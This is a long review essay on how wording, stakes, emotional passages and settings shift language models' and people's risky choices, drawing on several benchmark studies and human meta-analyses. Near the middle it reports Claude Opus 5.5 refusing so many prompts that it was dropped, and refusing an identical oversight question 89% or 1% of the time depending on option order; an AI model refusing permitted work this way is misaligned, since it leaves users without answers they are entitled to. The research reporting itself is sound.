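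Sofroniew and colleagues offer some evidence about the earlier steps. In one test, a user said that things in their marriage had been either "really good" or "really hard" lately and then, in the same words each time, asked for advice about an anniversary party. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active after "really good" than after "really hard" throughout the shared text, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. But the state of the marriage was relevant to the advice, and the test measured activations rather than choices. The vectors generally represent the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood, so a sad story might have little influence on a gamble several paragraphs later.

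Zhou's results also suggest that recognizing an emotion and being influenced by it can depend on different parts of a model. Some neurons were needed to recognize emotions in the original scenes but contributed nothing to the change in the building assessments.

None of these studies directly tested whether an irrelevant emotional passage changes a model's choices by increasing activation along an emotion vector. Such a test would place either an emotional passage or a neutral control before the same gamble, with no instruction to feel anything. If the emotional passage changed the choice, researchers could leave it in the prompt and remove the extra activation along the emotion vector. If that activation caused the change, removing it should restore the original choice, while removing an equal amount along a random direction should not.

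## How do the stakes and the setting change the choice?

Several recent models become more cautious as the sums of money grow, and some are more cautious when they choose on a person's behalf. But no published experiment on language models appears to vary both the stakes and the gain-or-loss wording, so it is unknown whether higher stakes make framing effects larger or smaller.

"Stakes" has three meanings here. The payoff can be larger, as when a gamble over $10 becomes one over $10 million. A consequence can depend on the payoff, as when points in a game turn into money. Or the choice can belong to a serious domain, such as medicine or war. These can vary independently, since a medical choice can have a small payoff, so changing one doesn't reveal the effect of the others.

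### Finding the certainty equivalent

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied all three kinds of stakes in recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They measured caution by the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a model values as much as a gamble.

In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chance. (These tokens are points in a game, not pieces of text.) The sure alternative ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each of the eleven choices 50 times. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of sure choices:

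P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount x at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −β₀/β₁. Suppose a model takes the sure option in 10% of runs at 7 tokens, 50% at 8 and 90% at 9. Its certainty equivalent is 8 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so the model gives up 2 tokens to avoid the risk, a risk premium of 20% of the expected value.

A model that follows expected value and takes the sure option in a tie will gamble when the sure option is 9 tokens but not when it is 10. Its certainty equivalent on the curve is about 9.5, so a score of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral in this version.

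### Small changes to the prompt

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the prompt affect the certainty equivalent. They report 37 rewordings, but the appendix lists only 31 versions, including the original. Some put the options in a table or replace "50%" with "5 in 10 times." Others are written in the style of a lawyer, a game-show host or a drill sergeant. A second set has 30 versions that each add one sentence to the prompt. They report 31 because they include the original.

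None of the 30 sentences is emotional. They concern what other people choose, who will see the answer, the purpose of the exercise, the model's past choices or the importance of the tokens. The distractions include "It is a Tuesday" and a passage about rocks. The closest to an emotional appeal is "These Tokens matter a great deal; this is the round that counts," which is about stakes. None of the rewordings turns gains into losses. Steady choices in this test are therefore not evidence that a model resists irrelevant emotion or gain-loss framing.

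The table shows how far the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens. The first column is a standard deviation, and the others are the largest difference between versions.

| Model | Repeated runs | Rewordings | Added sentences | Order of options | Choices shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
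| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are spreads, so a larger number means less stability. Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. A difference of 0.9 tokens is 9% of the gamble's expected value, enough to change some choices near the switching point.

The figures for rewordings and added sentences leave out the most extreme fifth of the versions, or about six of 31. A few sentences could therefore have strong effects that the table doesn't show. Nine of the 30 sentences are about the tokens' value or importance, and the table doesn't separate them from the rest.

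### Why newer GPT models are steadier

Newer OpenAI models are generally steadier and closer to risk-neutral. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less regularly, but by GPT-5.6 they were also within half a token of risk-neutral. This comparison varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether the choices were presented together and whether the model explained its answers, but it didn't include the rewordings or added sentences.

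Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate expected values and base their choices on them. This would also make them ignore the frame when one option is worth more. In support of this explanation, older models came closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the options easier to compare.

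A later analysis of written reasoning from old and new models in seven families complicates this explanation. Most of the older models already calculated the expected value, usually correctly, even when they went on to choose the option worth less. Details of the scenario outweighed the numbers more often in their reasoning than in that of newer models. The main change therefore seems to be that newer models more often choose the option their calculation favors. In the GPT family, the newer model also calculated more often, with GPT-4o stating an expected value in 54% of its answers and GPT-5.6 in 94%. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually decides.

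### From $10 to $10 million

To test the effect of payoff size, the researchers used gambles that pay 50% more or 50% less than their expected value. The smallest pays $5 or $15, and the largest pays $5 million or $15 million. They paired each gamble with 41 sure amounts between its two payoffs. The table gives approximate risk premiums.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
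| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |

Claude Opus 5's premium for the smallest gamble is 5%, so the gamble's certainty equivalent is about $9.50. The model would usually gamble rather than take a sure $9. For the largest gamble, the premium is 15% and the certainty equivalent is about $8.5 million. The model would usually take a sure $9 million instead, even though the choice has the same proportions, and would give up $1 million on average.

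GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable and risk-neutral in the game with tokens, yet it grew more cautious as the dollar amounts rose. So a test at one payoff size doesn't predict how a model will handle a much larger one. Mikaelson and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the growing caution, neither of which the experiment tests. The models may have learned the pattern from their training data, since people also tend to take fewer risks when more money is at stake, or safety training may have made them more careful with important decisions.

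The contrast between leading models and smaller open ones is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate test, the gamble could pay nothing, and its average payoff rose only from $4 to $200. Llama 4 Maverick's premium grew from about 15% to 38% of the expected value, and the premium of GLM-5.2, another open model, grew from about 31% to 68%. The prompt in the $10 million experiment included the gamble's expected value, which may have made a risk-neutral answer easier for Llama. The gambles also differed in how far apart their payoffs were.

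### When growing caution is reasonable

Becoming more cautious as payoffs grow is not a framing effect, because the outcomes themselves change. It can also be consistent with expected utility theory, in which an extra dollar can matter less to someone who already has many.

Suppose a person has $100,000 and values total wealth by its logarithm, a common assumption in economics. For this person, the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays L or H with equal chance is:

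CE = √((100,000 + L)(100,000 + H)) − 100,000

The $5-or-$15 gamble hardly changes the person's wealth, so the risk premium is almost zero. The premium is about 1% when the average payoff is $10,000, 6% at $100,000, and 13% at $10 million. In that last gamble, the person is sure to get $5 million, which would transform their life, and another $10 million would add much less.

Prospect theory's usual formula doesn't predict this growth. With the exponent of 0.88, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies the value of both options by about 437, so their ranking stays the same. If we ignore decision weights, the premium for these gambles would be about 1.6% at every payoff size.

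Whether the models' caution is appropriate depends on whose money it is. A retired couple might want an adviser that accepts a sure $9 million. A fund that makes hundreds of independent investments can expect its gains and losses to average out, so paying such large premiums would lose it money over time. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who tests a model on a small sum, sees it choose as the manager would, then puts it in charge of the whole portfolio. A 5% premium on a $10 gamble is harder to justify for anyone, since neither result would noticeably change their finances.

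### Larger rewards in other tasks

Larger numbers can also make a model less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had models divide 100 points between two investments in each of 25 rounds. Only one investment paid out, and each had an equal chance of being picked. The returns per point changed from round to round, so the researchers could check whether one set of preferences explained all 25 choices. A consistency score of 1 means that one set could explain them all. A score of 0.8 means, roughly, that the choices make sense only if the model was willing to waste up to a fifth of its budget.

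Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980 with the original returns. When the researchers multiplied every return by 10, 100 and 1,000, its score fell to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. Multiplying every return by the same factor doesn't make the relative trade-offs harder, so the small model may just have handled large numbers badly. The paper doesn't describe this decline for the three other models it tested, including GPT-4o.

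Models also differ in how they respond to larger sums in bargaining games. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models offer another player a share of a sum that ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. People in an earlier experiment offered smaller shares as the total grew. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced the share it offered. The shares offered by the others rose and fell or stayed about level.

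Bigger rewards may also make models more patient. According to *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025), larger rewards tend to make people more averse to risk but more willing to wait. For example, someone might prefer $10 today to $12 next month, but $12,000 next month to $10,000 today. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* describes the same increase in patience in language models.

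The effect of reward size is not a framing effect in the sense used here, despite that paper's title. The paper also found a "hidden-zero" effect, which does come from rewording "$10 today" as "$10 today and $0 next month" to spell out what was already implied. To explain the models' patience, the paper points out that they represent large sums of money more closely to words about delay and the future. This correlation doesn't show that these associations cause the choices.

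Tak and colleagues found less orderly behavior when models chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A chooser with stable preferences should be more willing to wait when the extra reward is larger or the delay is shorter. Most models, including several reasoning models, did not follow this pattern. The later rewards were only about $25, $55 and $85, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of very large rewards.

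### Choosing for a person and attaching a consequence

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. The model chose for itself, for another AI or for a person whose preferences it had to estimate. In another version, the person's tokens were worth $10 each. The table gives certainty equivalents in tokens, where 9.5 is again risk-neutral.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person | Change when the person's tokens become money |
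|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 | +0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 | −0.10 (not reliable) |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 | +0.02 (not reliable) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 | −0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 | +0.06 (not reliable) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0.00 |

The first five models were more cautious when choosing for a person than when choosing for themselves. The other four of the nine, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no reliable difference. The extra caution is sensible, because people tend to dislike risk and the model is supposed to estimate what the person would want. Who benefits is relevant to the choice, so this isn't a framing effect either.

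When the model chose for itself or another AI, the attached consequence was either more computing power or stronger steering toward helpful behavior. Across all recipients, 20 of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable change, 18 of them toward caution. Claude Opus 5 changed most among the usable comparisons. Its certainty equivalent fell by about 1.1 tokens when its own tokens determined the steering, and by 0.5 when they determined computing power. Most of the other changes were well under one token, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change at all.

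These consequences existed only in the prompt, and the researchers did not try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the money, computing power or steering. The results show how models respond to described consequences, which may differ from how they respond to real ones.

### Serious settings and explicit thresholds

A serious subject doesn't make every model cautious. The researchers wrote 13 short scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about an AI system's own resources or powers. In one, a new treatment gives half of patients 15 more years of life and the other half 2, while the alternative gives every patient 8.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated this choice much like a bare gamble with the same numbers.

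Both models became much more cautious when investing teachers' pensions. They chose between a fund that returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years and one with a fixed return. Their explanations mention the duty to protect retirees and the harm of a shortfall. The models are, if anything, more cautious than measured, because the measure assumes that a fixed 7% is equal to the gamble. Over ten years, $1 grows to about $1.97 at 7%, while the gamble averages $2.16 because the higher return compounds.

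In nine of the 13 scenarios, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than its choices on bare gambles would predict. The largest change came in a scenario about how many decisions it could make without human review. In one run, it chose a guaranteed 14 in every 100 decisions over an even chance of 80 or 10. It explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its errors. If it doesn't consider more independence better, turning down the gamble reflects its view of oversight more than a dislike of risk.

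Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many prompts that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. On the same question about independence, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, even though the facts were identical.

Choices were steadier in scenarios where a bad result triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. In an invented example, regulators will close a bank if its reserves fall below 10%. One plan is certain to leave reserves at 12%, and another leaves them at either 20% or 6% with equal chance. The second plan has a higher average, 13%, but a 50% chance of closing the bank. Even someone with no general dislike of risk could reasonably choose the first plan.

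In three such scenarios, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 1% to 6% of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. In three others, where a low result was merely a lower number, they moved it by 15% to 24%. Models were also cautious in the second group, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a stated threshold gives a model one clear rule to follow, while in the other scenarios it has to decide each time whether to maximize the number or hold back. Six scenarios are too few to establish this.

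### When the setting changes the facts

A scenario's setting can also affect whether a model's choices fit prospect theory. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with thinking on and off) on new scenarios, each with a gain version and a loss version. Each scenario offers a choice between a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value.

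| Scenario | Safe option, gain version | Safe option, loss version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | +80.8 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | +42.3 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | +30.4 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | +15.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3.2 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −5.9 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −45.6 |

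In the sports and military scenarios, the models took more risks in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts, but they took fewer in the career scenario. Payne concludes that models learn different risk-taking habits from the language of different activities, and that military scenarios produce much larger framing effects than civilian ones. The second claim is too broad, because the two largest differences are in sports and careers.

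Several of these differences also come from changes in the facts. In the gain version of the championship, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who is that far behind has good reason to try something desperate, and GPT-4o cited the deficit when it chose the riskiest play. The gain version of the career scenario describes fast-growing fields, while the loss version describes an industry that is shrinking and laying people off, which is a good reason to accept a guaranteed job.

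In the maritime and border scenarios, the two versions are closer to rewordings of each other. In both, a rival state has occupied territory that the player's state claims. But the loss version warns that the territory may be lost for good, while the gain version describes an opportunity to expand control. The differences of 30 and 42 points may therefore reflect both a framing effect and a response to that warning.

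The models almost never chose the riskiest option in the English-language disputes between states. Payne attributes this to the cautious language of diplomacy. But they never chose it in the business merger either, so caution about extreme options is not specific to serious conflicts.

Reasoning did not remove the differences, perhaps because the options have the same expected value. Both o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on switched strongly in the championship scenario and took more risks in the loss versions of the maritime and border scenarios.

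When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 almost always called the options equal in both versions, and they always took the safe one if they had to choose. Payne sees this as proof that the effect comes from language. But in its answers, o3 treated the value of an outcome as directly proportional to its size, apparently because the problem specified this. The options are equally good under that assumption, so the result is weak evidence about what the story's wording contributed. A better comparison would keep the story and remove only the gain or loss wording.

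### Do higher stakes strengthen framing effects?

None of these experiments can show how the stakes and the setting change the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes but used only gains. They expect language models to show framing effects and leave a fuller test to later work. Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of advice questions, but every question was high-stakes, so they had no low-stakes questions for comparison. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios put different things at risk, but they also differ in topic and in how precisely they give the odds, so a larger gap in one of them can't be attributed to the stakes.

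Larger stakes could plausibly widen or narrow the framing gap. In the prospect theory formula, larger payoffs increase the difference in value between the options. If a model chooses more decisively when that difference is larger, it would more strongly prefer the safe option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, which would widen the gap.

General caution could shrink the gap. If higher stakes pushed the share of safe choices close to 100% under both wordings, the gap would be small even if the wording affected the odds as much as before. Something similar may have happened with Chandramouli and Gernand's information cards. A stated threshold might weaken the effect of wording itself by giving the model a rule to apply, but the threshold scenarios did not include gain and loss versions to test this.

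A suitable experiment would describe one scenario, such as a reserve fund, with either $600 or $600,000 at risk. Each amount would appear in both gain and loss wording, with the same probabilities and proportions. The researchers would compare how much the wording changes the log-odds at each amount. They would also repeat identical prompts at each amount, because a model that becomes less consistent with large numbers, as Qwen2.5-7B did, would change its answers more often even if the wording had no effect. Separate versions could add a consequence or move the choice to a more serious domain while keeping the amounts fixed.

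## Are models more or less easily swayed than people?

Chat models that don't reason before answering seem to react to gain and loss wording at least as strongly as people do. Emotional stories hardly affect models when a clear rule settles the case. But no one seems to have given people the same cases, so we don't know how much less models react than people would.

### How much wording changes people's choices

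The usual starting point is a 1998 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by the psychologist Anton Kühberger, which covered 136 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.31. Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and for choices between two options it is usually close to Cohen's h. An updated analysis in 2018 found an average of 0.52 after correcting for unpublished results. *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, by Piñon and Gambara, pooled 51 studies published from 1997 to 2003 and found an average of 0.44 for risky-choice framing and 0.26 for attribute framing.

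These averages cover many kinds of task, and the disease problem produces a larger effect than most. A survey during the COVID-19 pandemic gave the problem to people in 42 countries. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports that 66% chose the safe program under gain wording and 37% under loss wording. This gap of about 30 percentage points is well below the 50 points in the original experiment. It ranged from about 19 points in the Czech Republic to 41 in Australia, though the Australian sample was small.

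Another pandemic study, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, found an effect of d = 0.69, compared with 0.60 in the earlier Many Labs project, in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. The difference remained among Americans alone (0.75 against 0.63). A real epidemic may have made the problem feel more serious, but the two studies also recruited different people.

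The effect also occurs with topics other than disease. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied the topic, the amounts and the probabilities, and still found an average gap of about 26 points.

### How irrelevant material affects people

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence that the law does not allow. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the judge's instruction did not fully remove the effect.

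In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but when it was unusual they leaned further toward conviction than jurors in a control condition.

Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people saw greater risks and made more cautious choices, while angry people saw smaller risks and made bolder choices. Ho and colleagues describe a 2008 study by De Vries and others that used the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game Ho's team later gave to language models. People in a happy mood relied more on intuition and their winnings rose sharply early in the game, while people in a sad mood deliberated more and improved gradually.

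A few experiments on people have combined unrelated emotion with gain and loss wording, but apparently no experiment on models has. Wall and colleagues summarize one by Druckman and McDermott (2008), in which people showed a framing effect after the researchers made them distressed, while enthusiasm weakened the effect. Cassotti and colleagues (2012) showed people pleasant or unpleasant photographs before an unrelated financial choice. After the pleasant photographs, the wording no longer affected people's choices, because they gambled less when the options were worded as losses.

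Emotion may work partly by changing which arguments come to mind first. Wall and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who had watched a sad film clip became less patient about money and were more likely to list arguments for taking a reward immediately.

### Gain and loss wording in people and models

The table compares people's answers to the disease problem with the choices of three models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested without information cards. The second and third rows come from *Online panels in social science research*. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace for small paid jobs. The Prime Panels row covers only people who passed a screening test.

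| Who chose | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap (points) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in 42 countries | 66% | 37% | 30 | 0.60 |
| People on Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 33 | 0.67 |
| People on Prime Panels | 64% | 37% | 27 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 1.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 1.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap of the six models in that experiment, and Llama 4 Maverick had the largest. Gemini's gap matches that of the people on Prime Panels in percentage points, but Gemini looks more sensitive when the gap is measured by h, because its percentages are closer to 100%. The other five models had larger gaps than all three groups of people on both measures. But the people answered one problem, while the models' figures are averages over four topics, and the models' gaps were usually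 smaller when they could read cards.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their original four scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, but used a different procedure. Every student saw the outbreak and the reserve fund first, worded as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, worded as losses. Before each choice, students could open as many as four cards, one at a time, and stop whenever they wanted.

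When students had opened no cards or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. The 19-point difference has a 95% interval from 8 to 30. The difference was −4 points with two or three cards opened and 6 points with four, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect had disappeared.

The 19-point difference can't be attributed to wording alone. Students may have been more willing to gamble with equipment and forest than with lives and savings, or they may have been tired. They opened all four cards in 54% of the gain scenarios but in 34% of the loss scenarios, which came later, so the group that opened few cards in the first half differs from the group that did so in the second. Combining all 792 decisions avoids that problem and gives 67% safe choices against 56%, a difference of 11 points, but the effects of topic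 and order remain.

With no cards, each of the six models had a gap of at least 23 points on the same four scenarios. These gaps are larger than the students', but not by enough to show that Gemini, for example, is more sensitive than students. Chandramouli and Gernand do not directly compare the sizes of the gaps because the tasks differed.

### When a group looks more consistent than its members

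Ge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about conversational models from a different test. They paid 360 Americans, recruited through the website Prolific, to answer six questions each about the pairs of gambles they had given the models. On their measure of frame consistency, people scored much closer to reasoning models than to conversational ones.

The test turned gains into losses, which changes the outcomes, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording. There is a further problem with the human score. Ge and colleagues treated all the participants as a single chooser whose probability of picking an option is the share of people who picked it. The score is lowest for a chooser that always picks the same option in both versions and perfect for one that picks at random, so pooling people can raise it dramatically. Suppose that one half of a group always picks option A and the other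 half always picks option B:

| Chooser | Picks A as gains | Picks A as losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who always picks A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A person who always picks B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The whole group | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The group gets a perfect score even though each member gets the worst possible one. When people disagree, the share choosing each option moves closer to 50%, which raises the group's score. A model that always picks A doesn't benefit in this way, because its repeated answers agree.

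Pooling people's answers may have made them look more consistent than they were in the experiment. When Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to choices between stated probabilities, their best estimate was that people chose almost at random between losses, but the confidence interval was extremely wide. Each person answered several questions, so scoring each person separately before averaging would show how much of the apparent consistency came from pooling.

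People's choices also had little in common with those of any leading model. The highest correlation was 0.42, with Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between people's choices and those of an imaginary agent that maximizes expected value was only 0.14, so people chose very differently from the reasoning models on these three pairs of gambles, even though the two groups had similar frame-consistency scores.

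### Are models a hundred times less affected by emotion?

Chun and Elkins claim that emotional stories affect models' decisions about a hundred times less than framing typically affects people. They divide a human effect of h = 0.3 to 0.8 by the models' h of 0.003, but neither number can support such a precise ratio.

Most of the human figures come from experiments on gain and loss wording, including the disease problem, and they measure a different influence on a different kind of choice. If we compare the effects of gain and loss wording on people and models, the models in the table above are more sensitive than people.

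The juror studies are a closer comparison, because jurors are also told to disregard something. Chun and Elkins put the effect on jurors at 0.30 to 0.45, but their table lists the original statistic only as "varied," so readers can't check the conversion. Inadmissible evidence is also often informative. An illegally obtained confession may be good evidence of guilt, whereas a hardship story doesn't change whether a credit score of 672 is below 680. Jurors also have to judge whether the evidence proves guilt, with no numerical cutoff to apply.

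Chun and Elkins also misreport one of their sources, although the mistake doesn't help their argument. They list the average effect in Piñon and Gambara's meta-analysis as 0.31, from 230 results, but its abstract gives 151 estimates and 0.437 for risky-choice framing.

The measured effect on models is close to zero, so dividing the human effect by it gives a huge ratio that depends mostly on chance. A shift one-tenth as large would have made models seem a thousand times less affected than people, and a shift of exactly zero would have made the ratio infinite. The largest effect on models consistent with the data is more informative. The table converts the far end of several confidence intervals into h and compares it with a human effect of 0.3.

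| Result for models | Far end of the interval | Approximate h | Human effect of 0.3 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, published interval | −1.7 points | 0.036 | 8 times |
| Main experiment, rough interval from matched pairs | −0.7 points | 0.015 | 20 times |
| No rule against stories, story among the facts | +5.8 points | 0.12 | 2.5 times |
| Borderline "substantial progress" case | +17.9 points | 0.43 | It is smaller |

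The main experiment therefore supports the view that people are swayed at least eight times as much as the model, or perhaps twenty times, if people would show an effect of 0.3 on the same cases. In the borderline case, where the model had to use judgment, the data don't rule out an effect as large as the one Chun and Elkins attribute to jurors.

The main uncertainty is whether people would show an effect of 0.3 on these cases. Chun and Elkins argue that even a human effect of 0.2 would leave a gap of about sixtyfold, but people might react much less. The nine scenarios have clear answers, and a trained underwriter told that the minimum score is 680 might refuse an applicant with 672 almost every time, whatever the applicant's story. The human effect could also be large, since people make mistakes and feel sorry for applicants. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that no person judged their scenarios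 and call a direct test on people the most important next step.

The evidence from choices without a rule is also hard to compare. Ho and colleagues write that emotion did not bias their models on average, "different from humans." The human study they cite was about happy and sad moods, but their own main test was about anger and was too small to rule out moderate effects. Zheng's pictures did change the investment choices of older GPT models, but Zheng rated the pictures only from negative to positive, a scale that cannot separate fear from anger.

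### Why a similar average need not mean a similar process

Suppose 70% of people choose the safe option under gain wording and 40% do under loss wording. This could be because 30% of people switch and the rest choose the same option either way, or because nearly everyone is undecided and loss wording makes them somewhat less likely to choose the safe option. The second explanation is always the right one for a model with the same percentages, at least for a single prompt, because every run is a new draw from the same probabilities.

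A thousand runs of one model are therefore more like a thousand answers from one forgetful person than answers from a thousand people. More runs make the estimate for that model more precise but give no information about other models. The gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points across the models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, so a precise result for one would have been a poor guide to the others.

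Averaging over different people can also make each person look less sensitive than they are. In an invented example, half the people in a group each have a 95% chance of choosing the safe option under gain wording, and the other half each have a 50% chance. Loss wording lowers everyone's log-odds of a safe choice by 2. The probabilities fall to 72% and 12%, and the group's average falls from 72.5% to 42%. The drop in log-odds calculated from these averages is only 1.3.

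The 2020 replication of the disease problem estimated the effect of wording on people at 1.24 on the log-odds scale, while Chandramouli and Gernand estimated it at 2.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini may be more sensitive to wording than most people, or the human figure may be lower only because it pools people with different attitudes to risk.

Familiarity with the test problems also complicates the comparison. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers said they had seen the disease problem before. The researchers found no sign that this changed the effect, but their estimate was imprecise. A model trained on text that includes the problem could repeat the human pattern without weighing the options as people do. Matching the human average on a classic problem is therefore little evidence that a model chooses for the same reasons.

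Changing the problem in ways known to affect people is a better test of how choices are made. Wall and colleagues note that the framing effect shrinks when the gamble's description leaves out the "2/3 probability that no one will live." Prospect theory doesn't predict this, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to the gamble's value. One explanation is that people remember only the gist of each option. The sure option's gist, "some people are saved," sounds better than the gamble's, "some people are saved, or no one is saved," but the shortened description removes the second half of the gamble's gist.

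Wall and colleagues also changed which option people argued for first, and this weakened the framing effect. Researchers could do the same with a model by having it list its arguments and controlling which option it argues for first. If the framing effect shrank as it did in people, that would be better evidence of a similar process than matching percentages. Even then, the written arguments might not determine the model's choice.

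### What a fair comparison requires

People and models should judge the same new scenarios, each worded both as a gain and as a loss. Each person should see only one version of a scenario, since someone who sees both may notice that they describe the same choice. Showing the scenarios in random order would prevent fatigue from looking like a framing effect. Researchers can also estimate how much people differ if each person answers several scenarios, and how much models differ if they test many models.

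Models and people need similar opportunities to think if they are to be compared fairly. Many tests make a model reply with one letter, while people answering online surveys can usually take as long as they like. Testing models with reasoning on and off, and people with and without a time limit, would show how much this matters. Both groups should also have access to the same information. For example, if the information is on cards, researchers can assign the cards instead of letting people choose how many to read.

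Studies that compare how models and people respond to emotional stories should include people whose decisions a model might replace. Students can show how the public reacts to a mortgage applicant's hardship, but a bank would want to know how its underwriters react. Everyone should see the same emotional and neutral passages.

Such a study would need about 8,000 people to detect a 3-percentage-point shift with 80% power, half reading the emotional story and half the neutral passage. This assumes that about 35% of applicants win approval and that each person judges one case. The study would need fewer people if each judged several cases, or if nearly everyone agreed on the answer.

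The analysis should directly estimate the difference between the model's effect and the human effect. Suppose a model has a framing gap of 30 points, with an interval from 20 to 40, while the students' gap is 19 points, with an interval from 8 to 30. The model looks more sensitive by 11 points, but the interval for that difference is about −4 to +26, so the students could actually be more sensitive.
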